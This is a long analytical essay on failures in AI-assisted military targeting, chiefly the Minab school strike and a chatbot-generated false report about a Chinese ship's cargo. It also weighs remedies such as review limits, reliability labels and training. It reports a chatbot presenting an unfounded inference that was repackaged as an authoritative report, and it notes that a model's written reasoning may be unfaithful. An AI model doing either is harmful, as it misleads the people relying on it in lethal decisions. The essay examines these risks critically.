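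The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Centcom. Officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for months. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, meant to hold the report back until after the elections at the earliest, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon calls the report incomplete. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying The Atlantic, still listed the causes as unexplained.

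The published explanation therefore rests mainly on what people involved in the investigation told Bloomberg anonymously.

| Claim | Basis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Missile fragments and Cooper's statement | Trump said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened |
| Walls separated the school from the base by about 2017 | Commercial satellite images | Nobody has publicly disputed it |
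| An analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019 | Unnamed officials | The Pentagon declined to comment |
| Centcom's civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one | Unnamed people with direct knowledge | The Pentagon declined to comment |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Unnamed officials | Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |

### Seven years in the wrong database

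The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the main US intelligence database still listed the site as an IRGC facility. Satellite images showed that this listing was out of date. The site had new walls and separate entrances by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

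Officials told Bloomberg that an American analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. It is unclear whether the analyst realised that the building had become a school. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a note saying that it was a school, whereas Bloomberg's September account mentions only remarks about modifications. Such remarks would have given a targeting officer a reason to look again, but might not have shown that the building was a school.

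The people who prepared the strike also seem to have used old satellite images. The Free Press Journal cites a New York Times report that the images were about seven years old and didn't show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls that had been there since 2017. Either the images were older than reported, or they showed signs of the school that nobody recognised. The second explanation fits *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), a Semafor article which reported that officials had missed subtle changes in the images. Its sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, said that a reviewer who never compared newer images with older ones would have had little reason for doubt.

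A person looking for the school could have found it quickly. It operated openly, and Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that it appeared in Iranian business listings. So the database error was old, easy to detect and independent of both AI and the war. The remaining question is why nobody caught it in the last days before the strike.

Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon teams that the Biden administration built up after the Kabul strike of August 2021 to reduce harm to civilians. The teams mapped the civilian buildings around a target, estimated who might be there and suggested less risky ways to attack. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that the number of staff across several teams fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20.

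Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials blame both the cuts and a decision to leave the remaining staff out of planning, so the site might have gone unreviewed even without the cuts. Such reviews were routine in recent years but never mandatory. A review might not have exposed the mistake, since reviewers who relied on the same database and images would have started from the same false label.

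### Did the reviewers have enough time?

US forces hit about one target every 86 seconds on the first day, but separate teams can review targets in parallel. The time available for each target is:

minutes per target = number of teams × minutes available / number of targets

The table is based on teams working in shifts around the clock, so each team covers all 1,440 minutes in a day. Twenty teams have 28,800 minutes in total, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

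| Review teams | Targets per team | Minutes per target over 24 hours | Minutes per target over 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 200 | 7.2 | 14 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 29 |
| 20 | 50 | 29 | 58 |

The rate of strikes alone doesn't show that reviewers were rushed. Nobody has published the number of teams, and the review didn't have to take place on the day of the attack. Albergotti's sources describe Minab as a deliberate target, probably from a list the military had compiled over decades. They say reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike.

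The direct testimony is better evidence of haste. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. They also said that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Faster preparation could have left staff more time for checking. Whether it did is unknown, but the shortened schedule suggests that it didn't.

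Anyone assessing harm to civilians had little time. If reviewing one target takes 30 minutes, reviewing 1,000 takes 500 hours. Centcom's former team of ten could have finished in a little over a working week, but the one remaining person would have needed more than twelve weeks.

Laurie Blank, a special counsel at the Pentagon until 2024, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as haste in response to an attack. She has a strong point, because the building in Minab would still have been there the next day. Planners did have a military reason to hurry, which was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. That justifies hitting launchers and headquarters first, but it is a weaker reason to rush a strike on a site that nobody had confirmed was still in military use.

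Still, more time would have helped only if somebody had used it to check sources outside the database. The Free Press Journal reports that the people involved were highly confident that the site belonged to the IRGC. A team that had 29 minutes and trusted the database entry might have used the time to choose the weapon instead of checking the target.

### What the staff expected of Maven

The officials mainly criticized what people believed about AI. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about a target, and the officials couldn't explain why staff expected this. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users of such tools often come to expect things the contracts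 don't promise.

If the officials are right, this was an unusual omission error, because Centcom staff seem to have been reassured by the lack of a warning when there was no alarm to give one. The students in Skitka's study relied on a real monitor, and when it gave no alert, there was usually no problem.

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 sites on a list are out of date. If a program flags nine of them and staff remove those nine, a site without a warning has about a 0.1% chance of being out of date. If the program flags none, the chance is still 1%. The screen shows no warning beside the remaining sites in either case, so a user has to know what the program checks to tell the difference.

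Palantir's reply is fair about the contract, but it doesn't settle whether the product was well designed. A map that merges more than 150 kinds of data can make a twelve-year-old entry look as current as one from this morning. Palantir has since added a function that checks for signs that a target should be disqualified, which suggests that such a check was technically possible.

Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can compare thousands of images and search public listings faster than people can. That is plausible if someone had told the AI to make those checks. But his sources also say staff would send an image for detailed computer comparison only after a person had noticed something odd, and it seems nobody did at Minab. He published in March, before the investigators' accounts of overreliance on Maven emerged, so his conclusion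 that people and not AI were to blame needs qualifying. People may have failed to check partly because of what they believed about the AI.

A United Nations fact-finding mission judged the failure more severely, saying in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence". In a non-binding 18-page report, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to Hindustan Times. A White House spokeswoman replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's finding concerns the duty to verify targets, which applies whatever software a military uses.

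Bad data is the best supported of the possible causes, because the false label is well documented and the strike could hardly have happened without it. Policy comes next, since the government chose the date, the size of the first assault and the cuts, and the military chose not to consult the remaining civilian-harm staff. Haste and automation bias probably made a correction less likely, but the evidence for both is anonymous testimony about an unpublished report.

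The same thing could have happened without AI. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after the CIA mistook the building for a Yugoslav military supply agency. The embassy had moved there three years earlier, but the databases meant to protect it still held the old address. At Minab, staff working without Maven would have had the same false entry. They might have prepared fewer targets for the first day and left the site off the list, but IRGC naval forces were a high priority, so they might equally have included it.

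### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the Minab case, a false entry stayed in a database for years. In the spring of 2026, a false claim about a Chinese ship appeared, spread through the US military and nearly led to a boarding. The story became public on 18 September, when CNN published Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

Everything known about the incident comes from anonymous sources. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's article at length. Four sources said the military planned to intercept the ship, in the Middle East, because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One called the report "entirely false" and said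 it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the special operations command for the Pacific didn't respond to CNN, so the government has neither confirmed nor denied the story.

The mistake began when an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, or cargo list. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and produced a conclusion about the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of the CNN story, describes this as the kind of document military officials trust.

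That second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. CNN couldn't find out what the cargo really was, so the wording below is an invented example of how a guess can come to be treated as fact.

| Stage | What the text might say | What a reader can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "Industrial valves, 40 crates" | What the shipper declared |
| Chatbot's answer | "The valves may be intended for uranium enrichment" | A machine has made an inference |
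| Standard report | "The ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme" | Neither who made the inference nor how uncertain it was |

An officer who saw the chatbot's answer would have known to ask what it was based on. But nothing in the finished report revealed that the judgement came from a machine, so an officer who received it would reasonably have assumed that a trained analyst had weighed the evidence. That isn't automation bias in the usual sense, because the officer would be trusting a familiar report format, which had earned that trust when people wrote the reports.

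News coverage of the incident lost details in much the same way. In CNN's text, as Slashdot quotes it, a single source said both that the report was false and that it almost started a war. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* attributes the two remarks to different people. Its headline also refers to nuclear arms on board instead of components of a weapons programme.

The operation stopped because officials looked more closely at the report shortly before the planned boarding and found that AI had helped write it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The published accounts don't give the reason for this closer look. It could have been a routine check that worked, though late, or one person's curiosity, which the military couldn't have counted on. TechRadar notes that nothing is known about any checks before the report reached the people preparing the operation.

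The officials had more time than an air-defence crew. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 360 nautical miles in a day, and aircraft can follow it all the way. Unless the ship was about to reach port, another day of checking would probably have done little harm.

The intelligence on the manifest may have been accurate, but the chatbot drew a wrong conclusion from it, so "bad data" doesn't describe the cause well. The analyst passed the conclusion on, which looks like a commission error, but nobody has said whether the analyst tried to verify it or had any means of doing so. Several sources told CNN that younger analysts are more likely to trust these tools without enough scrutiny, but they were speaking generally, and the analyst's age isn't public.

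There is some evidence that haste and policy also contributed. Some senior intelligence officials, including supporters of military AI, said the technology had put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that different parts of the government use different tools, with no single standard for verifying their output. The Pentagon has encouraged wide use of AI, and more than 1.3 million people used its GenAI.mil service within five months, according to TechRadar. It is unclear whether the chatbot in this case was part of that service or a commercial product.

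Intelligence agencies have made similar mistakes without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found no such chemicals. A human analyst could also have misjudged the cargo in 2026. But that analyst would probably have had to explain, step by step, how the manifest pointed to a weapons programme, and a colleague could have challenged one of those steps before any aircraft took off.

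## What reduces these errors, and what does it cost in speed?

Some remedies, such as requiring a second officer to check each target, slow down every decision. Others take time only beforehand, when engineers redesign a display or analysts update a database. The difference matters most in air defence, where a crew may have less than a minute to respond to a missile but its navy has years to prepare.

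### A display built after the shootdown

After the Vincennes shootdown, the US Navy began a research programme called TADMUS (Tactical Decision Making Under Stress). McCarthy, Johnston and Paris also trace the programme to the attack on USS Stark, a frigate that failed to defend itself when an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at it in 1987. The two crews had made opposite mistakes, so making crews slower to fire would not have been enough.

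The researchers first watched experienced officers handle simulated air threats with the Navy's existing equipment. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports that the officers mixed up track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some stuck with their first view of a track whatever they learned later. The threats were simulated, so such slips can happen without mortal danger.

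The team then built a display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who helps the captain direct the fight.

| Part of the display | What it showed | Mistake it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Track history | The aircraft's past altitude and distance as a line, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's | Remembering a climb as a descent |
| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat, and what an officer must assume to believe either | Keeping a first view despite new evidence |
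| Response manager | The earliest and latest moment for each required action | Forgetting a warning or a defensive step |
| Priority list | The most urgent tracks and their latest alerts | Fixing on one track and neglecting the rest |

For a silent aircraft approaching from a military airfield, the basis for assessment might list the airfield and the silence as evidence of a threat, and a steady climb as evidence against one. It might also list the assumption that the aircraft carries a weapon, without which it would not be a threat. The captain could check this, for example by sending a friendly jet to look.

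Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, explain that they deliberately left the data unfiltered because officers who tried early versions of the display wanted to see the raw data before deciding to fire. The display rearranged the information instead, but it also ranked the tracks and assessed whether each was a threat.

Eight teams of expert officers tested an early version. Each team played two scenarios with the new display beside its usual equipment and two without it. The scenarios imitated peacekeeping near a coast, with many ambiguous aircraft and little time. With the display, teams named significantly more of the contacts that a separate panel of experts considered critical, early in the scenario and midway through. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the critical contacts had become obvious. Teams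 with the display also took more of the required defensive actions in time and exchanged less sensor data by voice. They were no more or less likely to warn approaching aircraft or to point a fire-control radar at them.

None of these measures counts attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, the mistake that prompted the programme. The officers rated the list of evidence highly for avoiding such attacks, but their ratings don't show that it reduced errors. A crew that defends itself sooner could shoot down more airliners if it is no better at recognising them. Morrison and colleagues describe no runs in which the display's verdict was deliberately wrong, and they couldn't separate the effects of the display's parts.

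Many military systems get less testing than even this limited trial. Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2010) point out in *Decisions, Decisions ... and Even More Decisions* that claims of quicker and better decisions from digital support systems often lack proper scientific testing. The TADMUS results suggest that a better display may not slow officers down during a fight, because they can read an altitude trend instead of asking a colleague for it.

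### Judging first and checking twice

A change that slows decisions less is to withhold the machine's advice until the person has reached a view. The person can then compare the two answers, and has a reason to look again if they differ.

The experiment by Swaroop and colleagues with imaginary sick aliens allows a rough estimate of the lost time. When participants answered before seeing the AI's advice, they took only a few seconds longer per puzzle without timers, but about a third longer with them. The table converts the results with timers into totals for a 20-minute session, using the experiment's own scoring.

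| | Puzzles in 20 minutes | Points gained | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown first | 29 | 21.7 | 7.6 |
| Own answer first | 22 | 16.6 | 5.2 |

Answering first cut the losses by about a third and the gains by about a quarter. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It probably is for a headquarters choosing buildings to bomb, but a crew facing twenty drones may need the extra correct answers.

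An officer can judge ten candidate targets before seeing the software's ranking, but nobody can do that for 10,000 contacts. Judging first therefore works for recommendations but does little about contacts that a filter has already removed.

Commanders can also require a second person to confirm the target before any strike. A requirement should work better than a reminder, which failed to stop airline pilots from shutting down a healthy engine. But a second check adds little if both people rely on the same source. At Minab, according to the legal forum Just Security, officers reportedly drew up the strike coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency's label for the site without comparing it with current images, so a second officer reading the same label would have confirmed the target.

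In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, ten are wrong. Each check takes ten minutes per target. It misses any error that comes from a source the checker also uses and catches 80% of the rest.

| Errors that come from a shared source | Wrong targets left after one check (167 hours) | Wrong targets left after two checks (333 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.4 |
| Half | 6 | 5.2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 9.0 |

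In the last row, the second check takes another 167 hours and removes almost no errors. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, includes a proposal that faces this problem. It would have operators carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting cycle. At five minutes per review, checking 1,000 targets at each of the four stages before a strike would take 333 hours. The reviews would be much more useful if the rule required a different source at each stage, such as a new image at one and a search of public records at another.

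Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to name one accountable person for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target. This takes almost no time, but formal accountability had no significant effect on the airline pilots' errors. Its main benefit may be that investigators can later find out who decided.

### Showing when the aid is reliable

An officer who can check only some cases should check the ones most likely to be wrong. A reliability figure beside each recommendation could help identify them, provided the figure applies to the current conditions.

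An aid might be right 97% of the time in clear weather and 55% in dust. If five in six cases come in clear weather, its overall accuracy is 90%. In 600 cases, it would make 15 mistakes in the 500 clear ones and 45 in the 100 dusty ones. Staff with time to check 100 cases would see about ten of the mistakes if they chose cases at random, and 45 if they chose the dusty ones. Checking the dusty cases takes no extra time, but staff who are told only that the aid is "90% accurate" have no reason to choose them.

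Someone must first have tested how well the aid works in dust. CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their units may use a system. A commander might let this aid rank targets only in clear weather. Such a rule also protects people who ignore labels or don't understand them.

A wrong label can be worse than none, as reversed source labels were in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. People may also trust an uninformative label, as the West Point cadets did when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. A headquarters should therefore trust a reliability figure only if it comes from recent cases with known outcomes rather than from the manufacturer's brochure.

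Explanations are a less certain remedy. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti finds that they can help or harm. The effect may depend largely on what they contain. An explanation that gives only the reasons for the machine's answer serves to persuade the user, while the TADMUS display also listed the evidence against. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would keep a readable record of the reasoning steps a language model writes before it answers. They specify that this record should be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model really reached its answer. That condition is essential because a model can write a convincing argument that played no part in its answer.

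Reading explanations also takes time. At 30 seconds each, 1,000 would take more than eight hours, so a busy staff may do better to read them only for cases that seem doubtful from the reliability figures.

### Practising with an aid that fails

People who have only read that a system can fail tend to follow it anyway, as Skitka's students did. Training can let them experience a failure instead. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in 2008 with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. They still didn't check everything, and the experiment was small.

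Ordinary practice may not expose trainees to enough of an aid's mistakes. If an aid is wrong in 2% of cases, a trainee who works through 50 cases has a 36% chance of never seeing a mistake. If instructors raise the rate to 10%, that chance falls to about 0.5%. But trainees may then learn to expect a mistake in every tenth case and begin to reject good advice. Instructors should therefore score both accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice, and finish with exercises in which the aid fails about as often as it does in service.

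The Navy built a training tool as well as a display under TADMUS. McCarthy and colleagues describe it as an interactive course that sailors can take at their own pace, and say that budget cuts, smaller crews and more overseas operations had put more emphasis on training aboard ship. Such a course reaches many people cheaply, but it may not change what they do in a crowded control room.

Besides courses, CSET proposes that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination for their particular role and that units be certified regularly, much as pilots and their squadrons are. Each unit would also have an officer responsible for AI, who would record software faults and user mistakes and report them to a higher authority. Such a record might have helped USS Gettysburg, whose crew had not properly reported the faults in its IFF equipment.

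None of this slows a strike, but it takes people away from other work. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A two-day course for all of them would take 200,000 working days, or roughly 900 years of one person's work. If only 5,000 handled lethal targeting, training that group would take about 45 years. Training the smaller group is feasible, but somebody has to decide who belongs in it, and an analyst who never sees a target list may still write the report that puts a building on it.

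### Making old information look old

An out-of-date entry that looks current can still mislead trained staff. The simplest remedy is to show the entry's source and the date of its newest evidence, such as the last image that somebody checked for a school. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building in Minab several times without anyone updating the database, so a label reading "last reviewed 2025" would have made that entry look current.

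An expiry date removes an entry from the approved list until someone confirms it with new evidence. If a database holds 10,000 sites and each takes 20 minutes to recheck, one round takes about 3,300 hours. Two full-time analysts could do that every year, but a monthly round would need about 24. Analysts can do most of this work before a war, so it needn't lengthen the decision cycle. Sites also need different expiry periods, because an office can change hands in a month while a runway will probably still be a runway in three years.

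Software can also search for facts that disqualify a target, such as a school's website or a new wall around a playground, whereas targeting programs usually look for evidence that a site is worth attacking. After Minab, Palantir added AI agents for this kind of check. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, a French news report, reports the company's statement that the agents check a step that Palantir itself doesn't run. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, disputes Bloomberg's account that some staff relied too much on Maven. He thinks human error is the likely cause, but defers to the Pentagon's final report.

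The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such platforms could already flag the age of data and prompt further checks, and that if somebody did feed in old data, the failure lay in how people had configured them. If that is true of Maven, the staff who expected a warning were less mistaken than Bloomberg's sources suggest, and the new agents partly duplicate something that users could have switched on. But the institute is describing these platforms in general, so its claim doesn't establish how Central Command had configured its own.

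An automatic search for errors takes much less time than checking everything by hand. Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains ten wrong ones. A program that flagged 80% of the wrong targets and 5% of the others would produce about 58 warnings. At 20 minutes each, people could investigate those in 19 hours, compared with 333 hours for the whole list.

Staff may stop checking targets that carry no warning. If they used to catch half the errors themselves, five of the ten would have remained. If they now catch only 10% of what the program misses, 1.8 remain, which is still a clear improvement. But if the program found only 40% of the wrong targets, 5.4 would remain, slightly more than before. With these figures, the program helps only if it finds more than about 44% of the wrong targets. Palantir has published no such rate for its agents, so outsiders can't tell whether they exceed that threshold.

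### How many targets should one person review?

Limiting the number of cases per reviewer leaves time for the other checks. A rule of 30 minutes per target would limit each reviewer to 16 targets in an eight-hour shift. The evidence for such limits is indirect, because it comes from experiments in which deadlines reduced checking. Nobody seems to have tested a fixed caseload in a real targeting cell.

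Sankar gave figures that suggest how a force could staff one. He said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. With 40-hour weeks, the old method took 4,000 hours of work, or four hours per target, and the new one takes about 14 seconds per target. Sankar sells the software, and his figures may leave out some of the work, such as legal review. If they are right, though, a headquarters could assign the other 49 people to checking. In two eight-hour days they could spend 47 minutes on each target, and the plan would be ready in less than three days instead of two weeks.

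That arrangement keeps most of the speed. A headquarters that moves the 49 people elsewhere gets its plan two days sooner, but its staff give each target very little attention.

A limit also needs a record of each review, because reviewers under pressure can approve a target after one minute and wait for the remaining 29. The hosts of Banner and Backbone's *Palantalk*, a US political podcast, suggest that listeners ask their members of Congress how long a person spends reviewing each AI-nominated target and who keeps that record. Software can automatically log the time and the sources the reviewer opened. The sources are more informative than the time, because a reviewer who has looked only at the original database entry hasn't checked the target independently.

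### What current rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing after the Iran war had begun, note that the directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. They attribute this omission to a presumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still makes the decision, but they think the software has already narrowed that person's options.

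They would extend the directive to decision support systems and require lawyers to review them as a "means or method of warfare", as they do new weapons. These systems range from route planners to target lists, and a full legal review of every map update would delay useful corrections. Limiting the rule to software that nominates or ranks targets would avoid most of that delay. Under the US defence act for 2026, a Pentagon team is also due to develop a standard method for assessing AI models, which could provide the missing error rates.

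Other policy favours speed. The Pentagon argued in its January 2026 AI strategy that the risk of moving too slowly outweighs the risk of imperfectly aligned AI. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned instead that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-assisted decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

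International talks on autonomous weapons have the same gap as the directive. The definition used in the Geneva talks covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention, which leaves out programs that only recommend one. *This Week in Palantalk* (Banner and Backbone, 2026) reports that the talks ended on 21 November 2026, after Russian objections, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The states agreed only to keep working by consensus on a text that may not be binding, with a time horizon of 2028.

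The general laws of war still require those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so a crew with 40 seconds is required to do less checking than a staff with two days. The US law of war manual says the rules on attacks "impose obligations on persons", so a commander can't pass the duty to a program.

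Better software may make a commander's duty to check targets stricter. If a program can search business listings for a school in seconds, the commander will find it harder to argue that checking wasn't feasible.

### When a check costs lives

Defenders of speed reply that delay also kills people. A crew that spends 30 seconds confirming that a target is a missile may die before it finishes. In 2003, the US Air Force ordered Patriot batteries not to fire without its permission. Waiting for permission could have led to deaths if Iraq had launched more missiles at the areas the batteries defended.

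The reply is right about some targets and wrong about others. On average, a check saves this many lives:

net lives saved = p × c × F − (1 − p) × d × T

Here p is the chance that the target is wrong, c is the chance that the check reveals the mistake, and F is the number of people a wrong strike would kill. The second half gives the harm from waiting, where d is the chance that the delay lets a real threat do its damage and T is the number of people it would then kill. The figures below are invented.

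| Target | p | c | F | d | T | Net lives saved by the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship | 1% | 50% | 2 | 50% | 50 | −25 |
| Mobile launcher near houses | 5% | 80% | 20 | 10% | 5 | +0.3 |
| Building that may be a depot | 1% | 80% | 100 | 1% | 5 | +0.75 |

Checking the missile would be a terrible policy. The building is clearly worth checking, even though it is very probably a real depot. The launcher is a close case, because if the chance that it fires during the delay rose from 10% to 30%, the check would cause more deaths than it prevented. The calculation counts every life equally, but a commander may give more weight to the troops who depend on him, which would favour firing sooner.

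Removing checks can also cause harm, though the harm is hard to measure. Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, counted 64 strikes there attributed to US forces in the two years before that and 153 in the two years after. Civilian deaths rose from at least 25 to at least 79, or from about 0.4 to 0.5 per strike. But Banner and Backbone notes that the United States also loosened its targeting rules in that period and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The figures can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of weaker checks.

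A force can settle much of this before the fighting starts. It might let a ship's system engage anything that flies like a missile within a set distance, allow ten minutes for a decision about a launcher, and require a recent image for any building. The weak point is the label that decides which rule applies, because an officer who wants to strike a building quickly has a reason to call it urgent. Summers wants allied governments to use the technology that speeds up targeting to improve oversight as well. It could require a reason for every "urgent" label and show a second officer how often those reasons turned out to be true.
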